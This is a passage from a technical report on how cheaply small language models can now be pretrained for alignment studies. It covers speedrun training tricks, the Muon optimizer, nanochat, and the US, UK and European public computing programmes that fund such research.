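The change to attention lengthened training sequences from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. Previously, the model compared each token with every earlier one in the sequence. FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature, can skip chosen pairs of tokens, so the model compares each token only with those in a limited window before it. Later record runs started with short windows and widened them during training, and used shorter windows in some layers than in others.

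Lower precision speeds up training because an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The contestants first used 8-bit arithmetic only in the output layer. In 2026 they extended it to most of the large matrix multiplications, and one entry that did this, along with other changes, lowered the record from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds.

METR classified each record with the help of an AI coding tool, so its categories are partly a matter of judgement. It attributed a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup by March 2026 to fairly simple changes, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known method. The factors multiply, so more original ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

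The three-minute recipe of early 2025 was 15 times faster than Karpathy's code, almost entirely because it needed less text to reach the target. Karpathy's code processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, or 3.7 million per second. The recipe needed only 0.73 billion tokens, which it processed at 4.1 million per second, a tenth faster.

The latest record takes this approach further. Brunborg used the server's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a short sequence of tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training data. During training, the model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some validation passages from sources such as *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. Most of the total gain comes from ordinary text, such as stock phrases.

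By the 6ND rule, eight H100s could train an ordinary 124-million-parameter model on only about 140 million tokens in 6.7 seconds, even at their full 8-bit speed. Many of the record system's good predictions come from the table rather than from its parameters.

### How Muon works

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust each parameter separately according to the recent history of that parameter's gradient. Muon instead treats each weight matrix as a whole. It works as follows:

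1. Keep a running average of the matrix's recent gradients. Call the result G.
2. Think of G as a sum of separate directions of change, each with its own strength. In mathematical terms, G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and S the strengths.
3. Replace G with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes all the strengths about equal.
4. Change the weights by a small step along the result.

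In a transformer, a few strong directions usually dominate G. Muon's developers suspect that the weak ones also matter for learning, and that making all directions equally strong lets the model learn from the weak ones sooner. The main evidence for Muon is that it works in practice.

Computing U, S and V exactly at every step would be far too slow. Muon gets close with matrix multiplications alone, which GPUs do well. It scales G so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and then repeats this update five times:

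X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each pass changes every strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, without the program having to compute the strengths themselves. Over five passes, a direction with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A direction that starts at 1.0 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them almost disappears. The strengths don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters for training.

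Muon's extra arithmetic is at most 5m/B of the training computation, where m is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens in a batch. For the speedrun in late 2024, with a width of 768 and batches of 524,288 tokens, this is 0.7%. Jordan puts the added time at under 2% and says that Muon needs about a third fewer tokens than Adam to reach the same loss. Muon also uses less memory because it stores one running average per parameter, while Adam stores two. It handles only the matrices inside the network, so the input and output tables and the smaller parameters still need AdamW.

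### nanochat: from raw text to a chatbot

The speedrun ends when the model reaches its target loss, so it produces only a text predictor. Karpathy's nanochat, released in 2025, builds a chatbot from start to finish. It trains a tokenizer, pretrains a model, finetunes it for conversation, tests it and runs it behind a web page where people can chat with it. According to Willison's *nanochat*, all of this takes about 8,000 lines of code.

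Karpathy measures progress by the time it takes to match the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, rather than the small one from the speedrun. The score to beat is 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's original 2019 run took a week on 32 TPU chips and cost about $43,000.

At release, nanochat took about 12 hours on eight H100s to train a model slightly better than GPT-2. That cost nearly $290 at the $24 an hour Karpathy assumed for the eight GPUs. By the end of January 2026, it took 3.04 hours and cost about $73. Many of the improvements came from the speedrun. In March 2026, a change of training data cut the time to 2.02 hours, or about 16 H100-hours, which would cost $44 to $78 at the rental prices assumed earlier.

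For a safety study, the later stages matter more than the record, because they can show whether an effect of pretraining lasts. With nanochat, a team could train three models on altered text and three on ordinary text, then finetune all six for conversation. Pretraining all six would take about 97 H100-hours and cost $260 to $470. Models of this quality can hold a simple conversation but would probably fail any test that requires sustained reasoning.

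Larger models have become affordable too. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a one-person project, inspired by nanochat, that trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours on eight B200s. By the 6ND rule, this run takes about 1,060 reference H100-hours, which would cost $2,900 to $5,100 at the assumed prices. Vergnes paid $998, or about $2.90 per B200-hour, which is close to the price of an H100. Comparing two such models would cost about $2,000, not counting debugging time.

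### What academic researchers can train on their own machines

Few university researchers have eight H100s. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Seventeen percent said they ran pretraining experiments with models of under a billion parameters. The exact percentages are uncertain because the survey was small and recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth.

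The team then looked for the fastest way to train existing models on such machines without changing the training recipe. They always used three methods that speed up training with no downside for the user: compiling the model, using faster routines for attention and other layers, and doing 32-bit multiplications at slightly lower precision. They also tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods. These methods included activation checkpointing, sharding, which divides the parameters and optimizer data between GPUs, and offloading, which moves some of this data to the server's main memory.

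For each combination, they found the largest batch that fit in memory, timed a few training steps on random data, and multiplied to estimate the time for a full run. They tested nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Memory-saving methods normally slow training down. On several GPUs, though, the freed memory sometimes allowed larger batches, and the best combination of methods cut training time by up to 71% compared with using none. On one GPU, every method made the Pythia models slower to train. The choice of combination matters, because the median one took 2.3 times as long as the best and 1.7 times as long as using no memory-saving method. Searching for the best combination takes only a few hours for each model and type of GPU, so it is worth doing before any run that will last a week.

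The best-known result is for Pythia-1B, which EleutherAI originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't run the training to the end, but they estimate that four A100s could train the model in 18 days with the best settings, or 41 days with the default ones.

The 18-day estimate is probably too low. Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs. To finish in 18 days, each of the four A100s would have to sustain about 290 teraFLOP/s, more than 90% of its peak, and no run described so far has come close to that. The paper's estimate of 30 days on eight RTX 3090 gaming cards would require nearly 90 teraFLOP/s per card, but the paper lists the card at 70. The comparisons between settings may still hold, since every configuration went through the same timing procedure. But a team with four A100s should plan for about six weeks, assuming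 40% MFU.

Most safety comparisons don't need a billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the speedrun's smaller models are well suited to academic machines. The newest records are not, because they rely on 8-bit arithmetic and an attention routine written for the H100, neither of which works on an A100. The last record before the speedrun adopted 8-bit arithmetic, set on 4 January 2025, took 3.4 minutes. At the same utilisation, it would take about 22 minutes on four A100s. Jordan says using fewer GPUs shouldn't change the training result, though a chip with less memory may need shorter sequences, which does change it.

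### The 2023 study at speedrun prices

Korbak and colleagues trained 18 models, one for each combination of six objectives and three tasks. Each model had 124 million parameters, the same as the speedrun's starting point, so their study is a good test of how much the new recipes save. The first row below uses their 3.32 billion tokens per run. The other rows assume that every run stops when it reaches the speedrun's target loss. All the totals are estimates.

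| Recipe | Time per run on eight H100s | 18 runs, H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 billion tokens at the reference rate | 13 min | 31 | $84–$150 |
| Karpathy's code, May 2024 | 45 min | 108 | $290–$520 |
| Speedrun, early 2025 | 3 min | 7.2 | $19–$35 |
| Speedrun, March 2026 | 86 s | 3.4 | $9–$17 |
| Speedrun before n-gram hints, 2026 | 39.9 s | 1.6 | $4–$8 |
| Brunborg, October 2026 | 6.7 s | 0.3 | about $1 |

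At the speed of the latest record, all 18 models would train in two minutes. Compiling the code once would probably take longer, and generating and scoring thousands of texts from each model would take longer still.

The cheaper study would also differ from the 2023 study. In the early 2025 recipe, each model is trained on less than a quarter as much text. The toxicity of the best 2023 models was still falling at the end of training, so shorter runs would probably make the method look less effective. The speedrun's settings also suit general web pages, but one of the 2023 study's three tasks used Python code, for which a target loss of 3.28 would be arbitrary.

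Filtering changes only the data, while conditional training changes the data and adds two markers to the vocabulary. The other three feedback objectives would need new code because they change how the loss is calculated. Recent speedrun code merges the loss calculation with other steps in hand-written GPU routines, and the 39.9-second record calculates the loss from only a sample of the vocabulary early in training. A team would have to rewrite these parts for each of the three objectives, or use an older, slower version.

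The n-gram table is unsuitable for almost any study of training data. If a team removes hazardous biology from the model's training text but builds the table from the full collection, the table will supply the missing biology as hints. If the team filters both, it can't distinguish what the model has learned from what the table holds, which matters when a method is meant to keep knowledge out of the model's parameters. It is simplest to leave the table out.

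### Why time to target is the wrong measure

The speedrun can rank recipes by time because every entry trains on the same tokens and is evaluated on the same test. A data study deliberately changes the training text, which also changes the loss.

If a filter removes all medical pages from the training data, the filtered model will predict the medical pages in the held-out FineWeb set badly. To reach an average loss of 3.28, it has to become better than the unfiltered model on everything else, which takes more training. A team that stopped both models at that target would therefore be comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered one trained on less text. This stopping rule would make the filter seem to slow learning and improve the model's knowledge of other subjects.

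Tagged text has a similar problem. A model trained with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence has learned to rely on the markers, but the held-out pages have none. If sentences average 25 tokens, the markers also make up about 4% of the training tokens, so a team has to decide whether to match runs by total tokens or by the amount of real text.

nanochat's own records show how strongly the data affects the time. The switch to a dataset called ClimbMix cut the time to GPT-2 quality from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a larger reduction than any of the improvements to the code since January 2026. The validation loss fell by 4%, yet the CORE score went down slightly, from 0.260 to 0.257. The validation text probably changed along with the dataset, in which case the two losses aren't comparable at all.

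Settings tuned on ordinary web text may also favour the unaltered version of the data. Contestants have tuned the speedrun very finely. The GPU company Prime Intellect let AI agents work on a version that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200-hours, nearly as many GPU-hours as one *Deep Ignorance* run, while the record fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A recipe tuned this closely to one dataset may not be the best for another, so a difference of a few percent between two versions of the data could reflect the tuning.

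Highly optimized code can also hide mistakes. METR describes an attention window setting that the compiled program silently ignored for months, until an AI agent noticed. A researcher who changed the setting during that time would have measured no effect and might have wrongly concluded that it doesn't matter.

As with one-day encoder runs, the remedy is to train every model on the same number of tokens and test it on the same held-out pages. Here a team should also freeze one version of the code and its settings, use pages without tags, and report the loss on the altered subject separately from the loss on everything else. Training then stops at a set number of tokens instead of a target loss, and the loss is a result of the experiment. Another contest, NanoGPT Slowrun by Q Labs, is closer to this design because it fixes the training data at 100 million tokens and ranks entries by loss,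 with separate tracks for different amounts of computing time.

Fixing the number of tokens gives up most of the price advantage. At the speed of the three-minute recipe, 3.32 billion tokens take 13.6 minutes on eight H100s, so the 18 runs take 33 H100-hours. That is slightly more than the estimate for the old recipe and 4.5 times as much as stopping at the target. But each model would train on 4.5 times as much text as the recipe needs to match the small GPT-2, so it should be better, ending well below a loss of 3.28 on ordinary web text.

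A fair comparison also needs some tuning and repetition. Trying three learning rates for each of the 18 combinations of task and objective, then repeating the best one with two more seeds, requires 90 runs. These take about 164 H100-hours and cost $440 to $790. On four A100s, the basic 18 runs would take a little over a day and all 90 about five and a half days, which many of the researchers in the 2024 survey could manage.

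### Do the gains hold for larger models?

Jordan says some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as limits on the output scores. But in October 2024 he scaled the recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters without redesigning it. Training the model to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code.

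At 124 million parameters, the recipe at the time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's code, so some of the advantage seems to have disappeared at the larger size, though the two baselines may not have been equally well tuned. About 90 records have been set since. Karpathy's use of speedrun methods in nanochat suggests that many of the later changes also help larger models, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

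N-gram hints help an undertrained model remember uncommon passages. A larger model trained on far more text would remember more of them without hints, so the gain will probably shrink with scale, though it is unclear by how much.

METR is cautious about the contest as a whole because training a 124-million-parameter model may have little in common with training one of over 100 billion. It cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains in AI came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

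The evidence is strongest for Muon. Its developers report a 1.35-fold speedup in the speedrun. In a test at 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with Muon matched the performance of the largest GPT-2 after 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW, which is nearly the same speedup. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two far larger models, have since adopted Muon.

A team that wants to repeat a small result at a billion parameters or more can use Muon at both sizes and leave out the changes with less support. PyTorch now includes Muon, so the team doesn't need the speedrun's code. One option in PyTorch follows the version by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and scales the updates so that the team can reuse the learning rate it tuned for AdamW.

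## The National AI Research Resource in the United States

Faster recipes let researchers train small models with little computing time, but a model the size of SafeLM still takes thousands of H100-hours. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing. Researchers in the United States can apply for free computing time through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, opened NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024.

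NAIRR gives projects time on existing supercomputers, most of them at universities, along with cloud credits and software that companies donate. The smallest award described below is enough for one SafeLM-sized run, and the largest is just enough for a suite of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

### From a two-year pilot to an operations centre

Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020, and in 2023 a task force delivered a plan for building the resource in phases. The pilot also met a requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, MeriTalk reported in May 2024, when the first 35 projects received their awards.

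NSF planned the pilot as a two-year test. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF kept it running while looking for an organisation to run a lasting version. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) as a partner.

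The award is $35 million over five years. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, lists the centre's duties: coordinating the organisations that provide computing, building a single web portal, training and supporting users, and taking over work from the pilot. The list doesn't include buying chips or computing time. Even if the centre spent its entire $7 million a year on computing time, it could rent only 1.5 to 2.6 million H100-hours each year at the prices assumed earlier, equivalent to running 170 to 300 chips continuously.

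The computing has to come from other budgets. NSF already pays for many of the university machines. TACC's director expects its new Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which NSF funds from a separate account, to serve NAIRR users who need large-scale computing. In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI computing hubs, which will work with the operations centre but aren't part of its award.

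The NSF office responsible for shared research computing awarded $249 million across all its programmes in fiscal 2025, according to an NSF presentation (2026). The operations centre's annual budget is about 3% of that.

NAIRR still has no permanent status in law. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it, but MeriTalk reported in September that the programme was continuing without such a law. NSF can keep running NAIRR as long as it has the funding and chooses to, but no law requires it to.

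### Who can apply, and for what

A project must involve AI, and everyone who uses the computing time must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists universities, non-profits, government laboratories, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. Only a few resources require US citizenship. NAIRR doesn't pay salaries or other research costs, so it expects applicants to have funding for those already.

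Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe four kinds of project:

| Project type | Purpose | Application | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Trying out one resource and measuring speed | Online form and an optional page, reviewed within two weeks | Up to 3 months |
| Research | Most research | Up to three pages, decided within three months | Up to 12 months |
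| Classroom | University courses and short training | Up to three pages, on a similar timetable | Up to 12 months |
| Deep partnership | Close work with a company | Depends on the partner | Depends on the partner |

In January 2026, NAIRR added sandboxes, which are environments for learning and testing, separate from the main systems.

NAIRR's research priorities include "interpretability, security and trust" and the creation of open models and datasets. Alignment isn't listed by name, but a study of pretraining data could fit under either priority.

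### How a research request works

A team can apply at any time. The process has six steps:

1. The team submits a proposal of up to three pages, which explains the goal, the computing needed and the team's experience. Reviews take place about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
2. At least two reviewers assess it.
3. A committee with a representative from every provider matches the project to a machine. It may change the machine or the number of hours.
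4. NAIRR announces the decision within three months.
5. The provider sets up the team's access, which takes one to three weeks.
6. The team uses its time within 12 months, files progress reports and a final report, and makes the results openly available.

Atkins, Miller and Cuma described the same process in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (June 2026). In the slowest case, a team waits almost four months before it can start training.

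A team that runs out of computing time can request a supplement through a similar process, and researchers may hold several awards at once. Awards do not renew automatically.

Two of the rules matter especially for safety research. The matching committee includes companies that donate resources, some of which also develop AI models. A team that requests only government-funded machines can have its proposal hidden from these companies. The openness rule could be harder to satisfy for a team that plans to withhold a hazardous dataset or a model trained on one, so such a team should ask NAIRR how the rule applies before it starts.

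### Estimating the hours to ask for

Reviewers look closely at how a request calculates its computing time. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) compares a weak request with a strong one. The weak request is for 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. It cites earlier experiments that took only 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours each, without an explanation of how they add up to the total. The strong request starts from a measured 500 A100-hours per training run, lists the number of runs for each task, and totals 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip.

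NAIRR Pilot's *Generalized Resource Estimation* recommends measuring speed in a short trial, using it to estimate the time for the full workload, and adding 20% to 30% for failed jobs and debugging. For example, a team comparing two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 600 billion tokens, would request 11,500 to 13,500 H100-hours, based on Sam and colleagues' figure of 4,600 to 5,400 hours per run plus a 25% buffer.

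That buffer would be too small for a study like the one by Korbak and colleagues, where the search for settings may have taken far more computing time than the published runs. The guide lets applicants list this search separately, as a number of extra runs with their own hours. Listing the runs is safer than adding a percentage for a study that compares training objectives.

Storage also belongs in the request. By the guide's rules of thumb, a checkpoint of a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 80 to 140 gigabytes if it includes everything needed to resume training. EleutherAI released 101 checkpoints for each pretraining stage, and keeping that many from one run would take 8 to 14 terabytes. Many computing centres delete files from their fastest storage after 7 to 30 days, so a team that wants to branch from a checkpoint months later has to move it elsewhere.

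### The machines with H100-class chips

In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed five government-supported machines with H100s or GH200s. The last column below shows the calculated time each whole machine would need to run a 60,000-hour suite, about the size of the main comparison by Tice and colleagues.

| Machine | Operator | Chips listed | Days for 60,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | TACC | 608 | 4 |
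| DeltaAI | University of Illinois | 456 | 5.5 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 18 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 31 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 | 31 |

Other pages give slightly different counts. NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs DeltaAI, lists 608 GH200s for the system. ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing research computers, lists 21 Anvil AI servers with four H100s each, or 84 chips.

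No project gets a whole machine for a month, so only Vista and DeltaAI are large enough for a suite of this size. The suite would take about 16 days on a quarter of Vista. A run of 4,300 chip-hours is more manageable and would take about 11 days on 16 chips.

NAIRR also has more than 800 older A100s. The largest groups are on Delta, another Illinois machine, and Jetstream2 at Indiana University. No GPU on the list of government-supported machines is newer than the H100 generation.

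Voltage Park, a GPU rental company, has the clearest offer among the donated clouds. It pledged one million H100-hours, according to NSF. Microsoft and IBM also offer cloud resources. Another option, according to ACCESS, is CloudBank, which gives projects a dollar allowance to spend on commercial clouds. At the AWS prices quoted earlier, 60,000 H100-hours would use $283,000 to $311,000 of such an allowance.

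### What real awards would train

NAIRR sets no upper limit on a research request, and Dahan and colleagues give no typical award for any of the machines, so individual awards are a better guide to how much computing time a project can get. The largest one covered here went to *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying how language models memorise their training data. The project used 200,000 A100-hours on a 64-GPU cluster in Nvidia's cloud, equivalent to about 130 days of continuous use.

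NYU Tandon reported a smaller award on Delta of 50,000 GPU-hours for a project on vision models, and the University of Utah reported one of 20,000 GPU-hours for testing compressed language models. Nvidia gave each project in its cloud at least four servers for at least a month, a minimum of about 23,000 GPU-hours with eight GPUs per server.

The table converts these awards to reference H100-hours, assuming every award is used on A100s at 40% MFU. Delta also has slower A40s, which would complete less training in the same number of hours.

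| Award | Reference H100-hours | Complete 4,300-hour runs | Covers a 60,000-hour suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Utah, 20,000 hours | 6,300 | 1 | No |
| Nvidia's minimum, 23,000 hours | 7,300 | 1 | No |
| NYU Tandon, 50,000 hours | 15,800 | 3 | No |
| *Hubble*, 200,000 hours | 63,100 | 14 | Yes, with 5% to spare |

The number of runs an award covers depends on the type of chip as well as the number of hours. NCSA counts awards on DeltaAI in H100 GPU-hours, according to its *DeltaAI Allocations*, so 50,000 hours there would cover 11 runs instead of three.

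A start-up project should be enough for the 18 small models of the 2023 study, which need 31 reference H100-hours. NAIRR caps these awards, but one DeltaAI server with four chips could do that work in about eight hours, or in under three days if such small models ran at only 5% MFU. Renting the time costs so little that a team with any budget might prefer to do that rather than wait two weeks for a decision.

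**A 4,300-hour run** needs a research award. The Utah award would cover one run, which is enough only if the team reuses a released model as its baseline. The NYU award would cover a baseline and two altered versions, with about a fifth of the time left over.

**A suite that takes 60,000 H100-hours** would fit only within an award like *Hubble*'s, and the 5% left over is well below the recommended buffer of 20% to 30%. With that buffer, the team would need 228,000 to 247,000 A100-hours, or 72,000 to 78,000 H100-hours. Reviewers also look for experience at a similar scale, so a team that has trained only small models should probably apply for a smaller project first.

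At the assumed H100 rental prices, the computing time awarded to *Hubble* would have cost $170,000 to $303,000, and NYU's would have cost $43,000 to $76,000. Awards of this size are well worth a three-page proposal for a university group.

### How many projects NAIRR supports

NAIRR has grown quickly. NSF counted more than 400 research teams in September 2025 and more than 800 research projects a year later. Another NSF overview reports 6,000 students. A March 2026 copy of NAIRR's home page on Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* shows 67 classroom awards.

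These figures count only successful applicants, so they don't show the rejection rate or how many teams received fewer hours than they requested. If Voltage Park's million hours were divided equally among 800 projects, each would get 1,250 H100-hours, enough for 40 studies the size of the 2023 one but less than a third of a SafeLM run. The same million hours could train 16 suites of 60,000 hours each.

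### Safety and alignment projects

NAIRR has supported some safety research, but the known projects include little work on pretraining data. The University of Utah lists an award to Daniel Brown for "Detecting Misalignment and Ensuring Robustness in LLMs". Other projects study backdoor attacks on large models and security problems in models that write code. The Utah article on compressed models also lists language model safety and security among the subjects of the first 35 awards.

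*Hubble* comes closest to an alignment pretraining study. It studies what models retain from their training text, which is the central question in data filtering. In April 2026, the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* featured it as a project by the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute that NAIRR had made possible. None of the project titles above describes training models on altered text to change how they behave.

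That shouldn't discourage applicants, because NAIRR has supported pretraining in other fields. Researchers at the University of Michigan used a 40-GPU NAIRR cluster, plus 200,000 GPU-hours on a Department of Energy machine, to develop models of molecules. In 2024, one of the first 35 NAIRR awards went to a UCSF project to pretrain a language model on clinical notes.

OpenAI also pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. These credits pay for using OpenAI's models, not for training new ones, so a pretraining study would need to get its GPU-hours elsewhere. It might be able to use the credits to grade answers or write synthetic text, if OpenAI's terms allow it.

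### Is it large and reliable enough?

Early criticism of the pilot focused on its scale. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, far fewer than large AI companies have. Most of that capacity came from Summit, an older government supercomputer that is not on the January 2026 list. The five H100-class machines on that list have 1,360 chips in total, and they also serve researchers outside NAIRR.

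This is less of a problem for alignment pretraining than for building a frontier model. CSET put the total computation allocated to projects at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOPs. If that figure assumes chips running at full speed, as CSET's capacity estimate does, the allocation would provide about 900,000 reference H100-hours at 40% utilisation, enough for 15 suites of 60,000 hours each. NAIRR could support a few such suites, but they would take computing time from hundreds of smaller projects.

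The 12-month limit is long enough for any single study described so far, since even the computing hours for *Hubble* fit into less than five months. But if a reviewer asks for another seed or a new baseline after the award has ended, the team has to apply again and may get a different machine.

Changing machines can take weeks of work because each centre has its own software, storage rules and way of charging for hours. DeltaAI also pairs its GPUs with Arm processors, so a team may have to rebuild programs compiled for ordinary servers. NAIRR recommends choosing a single resource unless the research needs several. The operations centre's portal should make it easier to find and request time, but the jobs will still run on separate systems. Some states also own machines. Utah's new supercomputer has 264 H200s, nearly twice as many chips as Expanse AI, but it serves researchers in Utah.

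The resource's most serious weakness for large studies is that it relies on donations. Nvidia pledged $24 million worth of cloud computing and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits, which together exceed the operations centre's five-year budget. But companies can stop accepting projects. Nvidia's cloud, AWS and Google Cloud were listed as "on pause" in September 2025 and again in January 2026. *Hubble* ran on Nvidia's cloud, so a similar project would have had to get computing time elsewhere.

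NSF is continuing to work with companies while building a more permanent structure around the government-funded machines. Those machines depend on federal budgets and priorities rather than donations. Starting in April 2025, NSF ended many existing grants, including some on detecting deepfakes, Government Executive reported. A team planning several large models would be safer training the baseline and the most important altered version first, so that it has a complete comparison even if it never receives the rest of its computing time.

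## Public computing time in the United Kingdom and Europe

Tice and colleagues trained their models mostly on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. It belongs to the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers free computing time, as NAIRR does in the United States. Elsewhere in Europe, researchers can apply to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, European governments and companies that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. Both programmes have offered awards with enough computing time to train several 6.9-billion-parameter models, but in December 2026 the UK had no open call offering academics that much.

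### The UK's machines and access routes

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The three complete runs by Tice and colleagues took 60,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 hours on the whole machine.

In June 2026, the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* still listed AIRR's other machine as Dawn, a Cambridge supercomputer with 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550 chips. On 15 October, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that runs the calls, replaced Dawn with Zenith in its entry-level route, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Zenith is also in Cambridge but uses AMD's MI355X chips, so teams that adapted their code for Dawn have to adapt it again. The £36 million upgrade was meant to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

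The government plans to expand AIRR's total capacity at least 20-fold by 2030 and has committed an extra £1 billion to this. For now, these are the main routes:

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
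| Innovator | UK researchers in any sector | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | Closed |
| AI for Science | UK researchers in any sector | 200,000–1 million | 6 months | Closed |
| AI open access | UK researchers in any sector | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed |

A Gateway applicant can expect access about a month after applying. UKRI staff sort the applications into three tiers every two weeks. When there isn't enough computing time for everyone, they use a partial lottery with priority for new users, so a good proposal can fail by chance. Researchers may apply as often as they like, but each application must stand alone, which makes it hard to build a large study out of several small awards.

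The larger calls instead have applicants review each other's proposals. In the *AI open access call*, each applicant had to review up to five, and anyone who missed the deadline lost their own chance of an award. The call closed on 17 July 2026, and projects could start from 24 August, just over five weeks later. The call offered 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five projects at the maximum size.

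Alignment fits awkwardly into that call, whose priorities were fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology, engineering biology and "AI for scientific discovery". Researchers would have had to propose a pretraining study under the last of these, which includes new algorithms and producing data. The Gateway route is a better match because UKRI's suggested topics include robust, reliable and responsible AI.

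Organisations outside academia, unlike universities, also have to cover part of a project's costs themselves. In a small organisation's feasibility study or industrial research project, computing time can make up at most 70% of the costs, and the organisation has to cover the other 30%.

### EuroHPC's access modes

EuroHPC JU (2026) has bought 12 supercomputers and is setting up 19 AI Factories, which give start-ups and smaller companies free support. Its AI calls separate industry from science:

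| Mode | Open to | Size of award | Decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies, start-ups and beginners | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Industry | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | About 2 weeks after a cut-off |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | Within a month of a cut-off |

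The award sizes come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from IT4I, a Czech supercomputing centre. The limits vary by machine. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* confirms that all three industrial modes are open and that Large Scale projects can last up to a year. Applicants to the AI Factories must be based in the EU, another country that participates in EuroHPC, or a country associated with the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme.

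A university team would normally use the science mode, described in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Awards last six months. The call explicitly covers large language models and ethical AI, so an alignment study fits it better than the UK's open access call. Application cut-offs in 2026 came roughly every two months, the last on 11 December, so a team that has just missed one could wait about three months for access. A company applying for the same amount of computing time would wait about a month at most, because the Large Scale mode has two cut-offs a month.

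The science mode measures computing time in node-hours, meaning hours on a whole server. The GPU servers of LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain each have four GPUs, so 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours equal 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours.

A call can be open while some of its machines are unavailable. According to a copy of the Large Scale page on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, MareNostrum and LUMI's GPU section were closed to new awards because of high demand. The science call lists both, with a warning that some of the listed machines may be unavailable. EuroHPC's planned expansion relies on AI Gigafactories, much larger computing centres from which EuroHPC and several governments will buy time.

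### What a GPU-hour is worth on each machine

Dividing a chip's useful speed by that of the reference H100 gives the conversion:

reference H100-hours per GPU-hour = (peak speed × MFU) ÷ (989 × 0.40)

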